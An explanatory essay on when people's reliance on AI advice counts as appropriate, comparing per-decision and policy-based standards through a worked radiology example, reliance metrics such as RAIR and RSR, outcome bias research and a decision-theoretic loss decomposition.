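# When is reliance on AI appropriate? Judging each decision or judging overall results

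## What is the disagreement about?

Doctors, judges and bank staff increasingly make decisions with recommendations from AI systems. No such system is always right, so they have to work out when to follow the advice and when to reject it. Researchers call doing this well *appropriate reliance*, but they disagree about what doing it well means. Some judge each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct, while others judge a person's general way of deciding by its expected results.

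A medical case shows the difference. A radiologist looks at a stroke patient's brain scan and thinks there may be a small bleed. The hospital's AI system, which is nearly always right, finds no bleed. The radiologist knows that in past disagreements over faint marks like this one, the system has usually been right. So the radiologist signs the scan off as clear, but the patient does have a bleed.

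Two colleagues agree on every fact of the case but disagree about whether the radiologist was wrong to rely on the AI. One says the radiologist was wrong to abandon a correct answer for the AI's incorrect advice, because hospitals keep a human reader to prevent such errors. The other says that following the AI was the better bet given what the radiologist knew that morning, and that a radiologist who did the opposite in every such case would misread more scans over a year.

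Members of the public split too. Researchers led by Michael Bernstein asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports. In one case, a radiologist and an AI system both missed a brain bleed. Half of the mock jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when the researchers also told jurors how often the AI was wrong in clearing a scan. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) gives that rate as 1%. The match with the case above is loose, because these jurors were judging legal liability and their radiologist had not spotted the bleed in the first place. But they disagreed about the doctor even though they all knew of the error, and a fact about the AI's general record changed some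 of their verdicts.

Doctors do follow wrong suggestions, at least in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the drops are a poor guide to how often this happens in a hospital.

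### The AI-advised decision

The radiologist's case is an example of a common process that Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call AI-advised decision making. An AI system recommends an answer to a particular case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. We can break such a decision into four steps.

1. The person studies the case and forms a first judgement.
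2. The AI system gives its answer.
3. The person makes the final choice. Going against the AI's recommendation is called an override.
4. Later, the ground truth comes in. This is the correct answer to the case, against which anyone can score the decision.

In everyday work, people often skip making a first judgement of their own, because the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. Experimenters usually require one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without it, nobody can tell whether a person followed the AI or simply had the same idea. The set-up comes from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. It is now close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies and found it in 20. Two of the field's main measures depend on it: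 how often people rightly switch to the AI's answer, and how often they rightly keep their own.

The fourth step matters because it comes after the choice. A court that uses an AI system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend may wait years to find out. When choosing, the person has the case, their own judgement, the AI's answer and whatever they know about the AI's record, but not the ground truth.

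### A thousand cases

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and the person answers before seeing the AI's recommendation.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Person wrong at first | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that the person or the AI gets right. The AI is right in the 690 cases where both are right and the 210 where only the AI is, for a total of 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The person is right in the same 690 cases and the 60 where only the person is, for a total of 750, or 75%.

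Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 210 + 60 = 270 cases. They agree in the other 730, and in 40 of those both are wrong. How people handle the AI's advice can therefore affect the result only in the 270 disagreements, unless they abandon answers that the AI has just confirmed.

The AI is right in 210 of these 270, or about 78%. That is below its overall 90% because the overall figure includes the cases that the person also got right. Someone who has just disagreed with a 90% accurate system would be mistaken to think it has a 90% chance of being right this time.

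*Expected value* is the average result a choice would bring over many cases like the present one. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. If a correct decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, then for a person who knows only that the AI disagrees, switching to its answer has an expected value of 210/270, or about 0.78 points, and keeping the first answer has one of 60/270, or about 0.22. Any single decision still scores either one point or nothing. Wrong decisions need not all have the same value, and in medicine they seldom do, because a missed bleed usually does more harm than a false alarm.

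In this field, *discrimination* is the ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, and it is separate from how much a person relies on the AI. Suppose two radiologists each review the 1,000 cases above and switch to the AI's answer in 200 of the 270 disagreements. The first switches only in cases where the AI is right, and ends with 690 + 200 + 60 = 950 correct decisions. The second switches in 160 cases where the AI is right and 40 where it is wrong, and ends with 690 + 160 + 20 = 870. Both have the same *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer, at 74%, but the first has far better discrimination.

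Under the per-decision standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Under the policy standard, reliance is appropriate if the person's rule for following or overriding the AI has the best expected result, given what that person can know. Fok and Weld call the first *outcome-graded* and the second *strategy-graded* reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the policy standard, in which the appropriate reliance level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.

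The two standards define *over-reliance* differently. Under the per-decision standard, it means following wrong advice, so the radiologist who cleared the bleeding patient over-relied. Under the policy standard, it means following the AI more than the best available rule would. By that definition the radiologist did nothing wrong, provided that the AI's record in such disagreements really was better and nothing on the scan could have revealed the error. Similarly, *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice under the per-decision standard and following the AI less than the best rule would under the policy standard. A person who could always tell correct advice from wrong advice would satisfy both standards.

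### Where the phrase came from

People worried about when to rely on machines before AI gave them advice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *misuse* of automation (over-reliance) from its *disuse* (neglect). The phrase "appropriate reliance" became common largely through *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people come to trust machines. In one of its examples of misuse, pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, the review cites paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

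Lee and See also separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person can have either without the other. They wanted trust to match what the machine can do, which they called calibration, and to vary as the machine's capability varies, which they called resolution. Schemmer and colleagues observe that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but did not define appropriate reliance.

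Later writers filled the gap in two ways. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2008) and Talone (2019) tied appropriateness to the combined performance of person and machine. Wang and colleagues held that a person who is right 50% of the time does well to always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. This view is close to the policy standard, and it means accepting that the person will follow the machine in the 1% of cases where it is wrong. Researchers studying AI advice mostly judged people case by case, by whether they followed correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones.

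Schemmer and colleagues give a reason for that turn. If an AI's errors are random, nobody can spot them, so it makes sense to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. If the errors follow a pattern, people may learn to recognise them, and then it makes sense to examine each case. The researchers chose to study patterned errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) still uses the case-by-case definition, describing effective collaboration as accepting a prediction when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. But Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in their 22 studies and no agreement on how to measure it.

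### Who needs an answer

Experimenters need a standard because the one they choose can reverse their diagnosis. In many studies, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too little. But Guo and colleagues note that when researchers score such experiments decision by decision, most of the loss seems to come from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as following the AI too much. The second radiologist above fits this pattern, making 870 correct decisions when following the AI every time would have produced 900. Scored case by case, however, the radiologist accepted wrong advice in 80 cases (the 40 bad switches, plus the 40 cases in which the AI confirmed an error) and rejected correct advice in only 50, which looks like over-reliance.

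Some researchers avoid the question and measure only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. But Mishra and colleagues point out that team accuracy cannot show why a team did well, since the same gain can come from adopting more correct advice or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

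Whether reliance is judged by each decision or by overall results determines what designers count as an improvement. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see the system's conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more, although the system was right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or not. Seeing the two conclusions did not help them catch its errors. A designer who wants users to reject wrong advice gains nothing from such a display. But if the AI is much better than its users, a display that gets them to follow it more could still raise the number of correct decisions.

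Regulators face this problem when they require a person to make the final decision. If the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, a regulator would want evidence that people can do so. If the aim is the best overall result and the AI is much better than the person, the person might do best to accept everything the AI recommends. Fok and Weld raise this possibility for AI systems that far outperform the people they advise, but they doubt that a person who has come to trust such a system blindly provides any real oversight.

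The disagreement is also about who gets blamed for a mistake. In the brain-bleed experiment, according to Brown University, nearly three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with about 56% when no AI was involved. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with the same missed bleed, in which nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, but 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice.

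In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told American and German participants about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy. The harm was the same in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision had been, from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople gave doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German physicians and laypeople leaned the same way. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting about equally. The ratings therefore depended on what the AI had advised and whether the doctor followed it. Because every patient was harmed, the study cannot show how much a bad outcome by itself counts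 against a doctor.

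## Why judge reliance one decision at a time?

The per-decision standard doesn't take an AI's good record into account. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version, in which a person should follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. The AI's answer is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results.

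| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Researchers turn this table into two rates. In the talk *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they reject.

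In the 1,000-case example, the radiologist who made 870 correct decisions accepted 80 of the AI's 100 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%. The same radiologist rejected 50 of the AI's 900 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 6%.

### Adding the person's first answer

In half of those 80 errors, the radiologist had already reached the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's, so it is odd to blame the AI for them. A person who accepts all of the AI's advice would have 100 cases of over-reliance by this count, although the advice changed the answer for the worse in only 60.

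Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major difference, ethically as well as statistically, whether an AI system led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway. So they also record the person's first answer. The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The researchers leave out the four in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they change it, they have followed neither.

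The other four combinations are disagreements, and they yield two fractions:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = cases where the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

The radiologist with 870 correct decisions switched rightly in 160 cases and wrongly in 40. This gives a RAIR of 160/210, or about 76%, and an RSR of 20/60, or about 33%. Over-reliance now means only the 40 cases in which the radiologist gave up a right answer. The next table compares the two ways of counting.

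| | Without the first answer | With the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice this radiologist accepted | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Right advice this radiologist rejected | 50 of 900 (6%) | 50 of 210 (24%) |
| Wrong advice accepted by someone who accepts everything | 100 of 100 | 60 of 60 |

The middle row changes most. Both rates count the same 50 correct AI answers that the radiologist rejected, but the first divides them by a total that includes 690 cases in which the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start. As a result, under-reliance looks negligible by the first measure and fairly serious by the second. There are now so many measures of over-reliance that Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026), in *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*, rewrote the existing ones in a common notation and calculated them all on the same artificial data to show researchers what each one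 captures.

RAIR and RSR also need to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows. They asked 199 participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's answer to each and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's answer had an average RAIR of 30% and an average RSR of 72%.

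Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 72% means that participants switched to the AI's answer in 28% of the cases where it was wrong, and they switched in only 30% of the cases where it was right. They hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, and mostly kept their own answers. Another group also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 39% and their RSR was 69%, so they switched in 39% of the cases where the AI was right and 31% of the cases where it was wrong, which suggests that they distinguished right advice from wrong at least somewhat.

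A design change can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that when the AI's answer came later or only in some cases, people accepted wrong advice less often but also disregarded correct advice more often. An experimenter who measured only over-reliance would have counted the change as a success.

### The case for the standard

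A person who accepts every recommendation adds nothing to the AI. In the 1,000 cases, such a person makes 900 correct decisions, the same number the AI would make alone. Raees and Papangelis discuss users who accept everything from a very accurate system and do better as a result. They do not call this appropriate reliance, because the users are "merely complying with the system". Their view is hard to dispute if the person is there to catch errors. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, notes that policymakers and practitioners want more human oversight, which would make users "the last line of defense against AI failures", but users who accept everything would not stop any of those failures.

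People also need discrimination to do better than the AI. To get above 900 correct decisions, a person has to override the AI in some disagreements and be right most of those times. Suppose someone who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones overrides it in 27 of the 270 disagreements, chosen at random. On average, this person will correct 6 of the AI's errors and introduce 21 new ones, ending with 885 correct decisions. More random overrides would lower the total further, so the best this person can do is match the AI by never overriding it.

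The more discriminating radiologist from the same example ended with 950 despite ten bad overrides. For a person and an AI to do better together than either could alone, the person needs some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though that ability need not be perfect, as Schoeffer and colleagues also stress. If such complementary performance is the goal, it makes sense to measure that ability directly.

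Total accuracy does not measure appropriate reliance, as Mishra and colleagues noted. If the hospital redesigns its software and the radiologist with 870 correct decisions starts accepting all of the AI's advice, correct decisions rise to 900. A manager who looks only at accuracy would see an improvement. But RSR falls from 33% to zero, because the radiologist used to catch 20 of the AI's errors and now catches none. If the AI later gets worse, perhaps because the hospital has bought a different scanner, this radiologist will pass on the new errors too.

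Accuracy can also stay about the same when people change how they handle advice. In the hotel experiment, the group that saw the highlighted words took up more of the AI's correct advice, but final accuracy was 54% in one group and 56% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement with the AI is no better a measure. Campagner (2026) analysed decisions about knee scans, heart recordings, X-rays and endoscopies, and found that clinicians and AI systems agreed up to 81% of the time, while the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably between these fields.

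The standard also draws attention to decisions where AI advice does harm. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a court brief in which lawyers cited six cases that a language model had made up. Even if the model's citations were usually real, that would not have helped the lawyers' client. On this view, an accepted error is a failure that somebody should have prevented, even when the average result is good.

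People can do just as much harm by rejecting right advice as by accepting wrong advice, so this last argument is weaker than it looks if it covers only the second error. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pooled six simulated-diagnosis studies with more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI contradicted them, the clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time, and the researchers concluded that neglecting good advice was a more common problem than accepting bad advice. The per-decision standard counts both errors, but researchers have measured over-reliance more often. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

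### Who uses it

Researchers who set out to measure appropriate reliance usually use the per-decision standard. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed used the four-way table and another 10 used RAIR and RSR. The remaining two used a scheme that covers all eight combinations and labels each by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. All three approaches compare individual decisions with a known right answer. The count somewhat overstates how widely the standard is used, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched.

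The concern that people over-rely on AI advice without thinking it through extends beyond these 22 studies. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and report that this concern is growing. They also complain that researchers seldom reproduce realistic decisions, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these rates to a hospital or a bank.

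Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* similarly advises product builders to "help users accept correct AI outputs and reject incorrect ones". It recommends showing users what kinds of mistakes a system makes, signalling when they should check an answer, and making the check easy. It also warns that such measures can backfire, since simply including sources can make people trust an answer more.

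Cabitza and colleagues want regulators to use a per-decision score as well. Theirs counts a disagreement between the clinician and the AI as appropriate reliance if the clinician ends up with the right answer. When the two agree and the clinician keeps the shared answer, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence rises when the answer is right or falls when it is wrong. The pooled score was 28%, and they suggest treating anything below 30% as poor.

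Much of that low score comes from the formula. The AI contradicted the clinicians in 27% of cases. A clinician who got all of those disagreements right, and whose answers and confidence never changed in the other cases, would score 27%. A regulator who adopted this score would need to know that before calling anyone's reliance poor.

### What it takes to apply it

To score a decision this way, someone has to know the right answer. That is easy in an experiment with fake hotel reviews and much harder for many of the tasks people now give chatbots. Liao gives the example of a cover letter written by a language model. The applicant may want it to be persuasive, the employer may care more that it is true, and rival applicants may ask whether it is fair, so there is no agreed right answer for the applicant to accept or reject. People also keep parts of what a chatbot writes, edit others and ask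 for changes, so there may be no single decision to score.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes judging such uses by whether people achieve what they wanted. By this standard, someone who relies on a chatbot and fails to reach their goal has over-relied. This approach still judges reliance by results, but researchers may have to wait days or weeks to see how a piece of advice turned out.

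Organisations can avoid the wait by planting errors in cases where they already know the right answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes exercises that test whether staff notice mistakes in AI-generated advice, and works through a medical example. Such a drill would need to include good advice too, or an employee could pass it by rejecting everything.

RAIR and RSR also require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can collect this record even when the adviser is a language model, as long as the questions have definite answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test, or estimate quantities from images, before giving them a model's advice. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions, people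 don't form an independent judgement before the AI's answer appears, and they prefer to study people who see the case and the recommendation together.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave, because once they have worked on a case they may be reluctant to give up their own conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the low RAIR in their hotel experiment. By the same reasoning, people who see the AI's answer from the start may accept more wrong advice than such experiments suggest. One remedy Schemmer and colleagues propose is to train a model on answers people gave without AI help and use it to estimate what a person would have said, though the estimate is only approximate.

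Even with both pieces of information, hardly anyone will score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues call that a theoretical goal, partly because some of an AI's errors are random. They use the term "appropriate reliance" only for combinations of the two scores at which the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, which the hotel participants did not achieve. So even Schemmer and colleagues, who devised these measures, use overall results to decide how well people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Fok and Weld, meanwhile, object to blaming people for errors they had no way to spot.

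## Why judge the person's policy instead?

Fok and Weld favour the policy standard, or strategy-graded reliance, because it avoids blaming people for errors they could not have spotted. Under this standard, people should accept the AI's recommendation when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

One objection to grading by outcome is that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. Under this standard, seeing the best doctor in the world would count as inappropriate if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. Similarly, telling a radiologist to follow the AI only when it is right doesn't help the radiologist decide when to follow it.

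The second objection is that the per-decision standard can judge identical decisions differently. Suppose two people apply for bank loans with the same details, the AI predicts that both will repay, and the loan officer approves both. One repays and the other defaults. Under the per-decision standard, the officer relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied in the second, although the officer had no way to tell the applicants apart. If nine out of ten such applicants would repay, an officer who approves all ten makes nine correct decisions. No rule could pick out the one who would default, and an officer who rejected one applicant at random would turn away a good borrower nine times out of ten.

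This objection depends on the cases really being indistinguishable. No two brain scans are identical, so a defender of the per-decision standard can say that a more careful reader would have noticed something. The objection is stronger for predictions about what people will do. Fok and Weld point out that nobody can perfectly predict whether a criminal will reoffend, because the outcome partly depends on things neither the person deciding nor the AI can observe.

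Fok and Weld's clearest example is a person who has been right 60% of the time, advised by an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 cases, the AI would make about one error and the person about 40,000. If the person is unsure of an answer and follows the AI in the one case it gets wrong, judging that decision alone would make the reliance inappropriate. Fok and Weld think this verdict is plainly wrong, and with numbers like these it is hard to disagree. But when the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%, as in the 1,000 cases, the best choice depends much more on what the person can see in each case.

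### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, well separated from the first, in which the man died.

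The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision with the good outcome higher 44% of the time and the one with the bad outcome higher 9% of the time. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still given better ratings to decisions that turned out well.

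A student might have suspected that the physician knew more than was in the description. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

A much larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), found the same effect. It gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death.

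These results suggest that knowing the outcome can distort how people review AI-advised decisions. A hospital manager who knows that the patient had a bleed, for example, will probably think worse of the radiologist's reasoning than it deserves. But the results don't prove that the policy standard is right, because calling the effect a bias already assumes that outcomes shouldn't count. Most participants in the replication thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said they shouldn't, and those 44 also rated successes higher.

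Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can be good evidence about a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad choice. Outcomes over a series of similar decisions also show how likely each result was, which is how people learn an AI's error rate. But a reviewer who has the scan and the AI's answer and past record has much less need to infer how good the decision was from what happened to the patient.

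Experimenters can avoid outcome bias by judging a decision by its expected score instead of its outcome. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. If it stays dry, someone who took one hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because taking it may still have had the best expected score given the forecast. Experimenters must also tell participants enough to work out the best choice, including how their answers will be scored. Hullman and her co-authors examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to support that conclusion.

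### Expected on what information?

The policy standard depends on whether a person can expect the AI to do better, and that expectation depends on what information the person uses. Fok and Weld list four possibilities. A person might consider only how often they and the AI have been right in the past. They might also consider the features of the present case, the AI's answer, or its explanation.

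Suppose a radiologist sees a small bleed on a scan and the AI finds none. The patient moved during the scan, so the image is blurred. The hospital has a record of the 1,000 cases, including the 270 in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Each row of the table adds one piece of information. The breakdown of the disagreements is invented. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 decisions would be correct if the radiologist used that information in every case.

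| Information used | Similar past disagreements | AI right in | Better choice for this scan | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The track record | 270 | 210 (78%) | Follow the AI | 900 |
| Also the case: the scan is blurred | 50 | 12 (24%) | Keep own answer | 926 |
| Also the AI's answer: no bleed | 10 | 8 (80%) | Follow the AI | 932 |
| Also the explanation: the AI highlighted the wrong area | 3 | 1 (33%) | Keep own answer | 933 |

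The better choice changes with every row. Following the AI is appropriate reliance if we judge by the track record, over-reliance once we consider the blur, appropriate again given the AI's answer, and over-reliance again given the explanation. So two people can both accept the policy standard and still disagree about whether this radiologist relied on the AI appropriately, because they have different views of what the radiologist should have considered.

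The track record alone can't lead to complementary performance, because it gives the person no reason to treat some cases differently. The features of a case can provide that reason. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera with automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognise such scenes and set the exposure themselves.

The AI's answer can help if most of its errors are of one kind. A person who knows that the AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and scrutinize only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think explanations, by contrast, rarely help unless they let a person check the answer.

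It also matters whether the person knows anything that the AI doesn't. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that statistical models have generally made better decisions than people with the same information. If a person must still make the final choice in such a setting, perhaps for liability reasons, the paper describes the designer's task as persuading that person to accept the advice as often as possible. If the person may have extra information, the task is to help them compare their own likely performance with the model's. The per-decision standard rules out the first aim, because pursuing that aim means encouraging people to accept the AI's errors along with its correct answers.

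The policy standard is much more plausible if evidence has to support the person's expectation. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 95%. The radiologist expects to outperform a 90% accurate AI, so they override it in every disagreement. Of 1,000 decisions, they get 750 right, when following the AI would have given 900. If a sincere expectation were enough, this would be appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld acknowledge that team performance may drop when people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI.

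### The policy, the reliance level and the results

A policy for following the AI is easy to confuse with the reliance level it produces and with the number of correct decisions that result.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives a simple model of how the reliance level is related to accuracy. A worker estimates their own chance of being right and follows the AI whenever that chance is below some cutoff. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the best cutoff is 80%. A worker with a lower cutoff keeps some answers that the AI would probably have improved, while one with a higher cutoff gives up some answers that were more reliable than the AI's. As the cutoff rises, the reliance level rises too, and expected accuracy climbs to a peak and then falls.

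The best reliance level is therefore whatever the best policy produces. Aiming for that level directly can go wrong because, in the model, the worker hands over the least certain answers first. Someone who handed over the same number of answers at random would do worse. Of the two radiologists with the same reliance level, one made 80 more correct decisions than the other.

Results can also mislead over a short period. For a radiologist who knows only the AI's track record, the best policy is to follow the AI in every disagreement, because it is right in 78% of them. But if the AI's errors are independent of one another, it has about a one in eight chance of being wrong in at least two of the next three disagreements. If that happened, a supervisor who looked only at those three cases would conclude that the radiologist should have trusted their own judgement.

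### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues turn the policy standard into a measurement. They treat the person's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. They compare the person's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker, who knows how often each recommendation is right in each kind of case and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

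The framework requires four quantities, calculated below for the radiologist who made 870 correct decisions. Each correct decision scores one point. The calculation assumes that the only useful information, apart from the two recommendations, is whether a scan is blurred. As before, the AI is right in 12 of the 50 disagreements over blurred scans. It is right in 198 (90%) of the remaining 220 disagreements, which are over sharp scans.

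| Quantity | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 900 |
| Rational benchmark | The best choice in each kind of case | 926 |
| Benchmark at the person's own reliance level | The best result possible with exactly 200 switches | 910 |
| Actual performance | What the radiologist achieved | 870 |

The rational decision-maker reaches the benchmark by following the AI in all 220 disagreements over sharp scans and in none of those over blurred ones. Guo and colleagues define the resulting reliance level, 220/270 or 81%, as the appropriate level. The radiologist's level was 74%, so by this definition the radiologist under-relied on the AI.

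The third row shows how much that matters. With only 200 switches to make, the rational decision-maker would use them all on sharp scans and get 180 right. Keeping the first answer would be right in 2 of the other 20 sharp scans and 38 of the 50 blurred ones. With the 690 cases in which both were right from the start, the total is 910 correct answers.

The 56 points between the benchmark and the radiologist's performance now divide into two parts:

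- *Reliance loss* is the part due to following the AI too much or too little: 926 − 910 = 16 points.
- *Discrimination loss* is the part due to following it in the wrong cases: 910 − 870 = 40 points.

Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 26 points here. They call this gap the value of rational complementation because it is the most anyone could gain by combining the two recommendations instead of always using the better one. The radiologist's reliance loss is 16/26, or about 0.6, and the discrimination loss is 40/26, or about 1.5. The two losses add up to more than 1, so the radiologist did worse than the baseline.

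The per-decision count suggested over-reliance, but a hospital that responded by urging the radiologist to trust the AI less would move their reliance further from the best level. At any overall level of reliance, most of the loss would remain unless the radiologist learned to treat blurred scans differently.

Guo and colleagues measure the loss in payoffs because a wrong reliance level may reduce payoffs very little. If the person and the AI were both guessing at random, for example, every reliance level would give the same expected payoff.

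### Old experiments, new diagnoses

The framework changes how we interpret a well-known 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system. The experimenters set the AI's accuracy close to the participants' own. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw explanations of one or two of its most confident answers.

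People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve performance further. The explanations raised performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI.

When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants had indeed followed the AI more often than was optimal, whether or not they saw explanations. But this lowered their scores very little. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as the participants did would have scored almost as well as one who could choose how often to follow it. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A designer who concluded from the original study that people should trust the AI less would therefore be addressing the smaller problem.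 Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed or fail.

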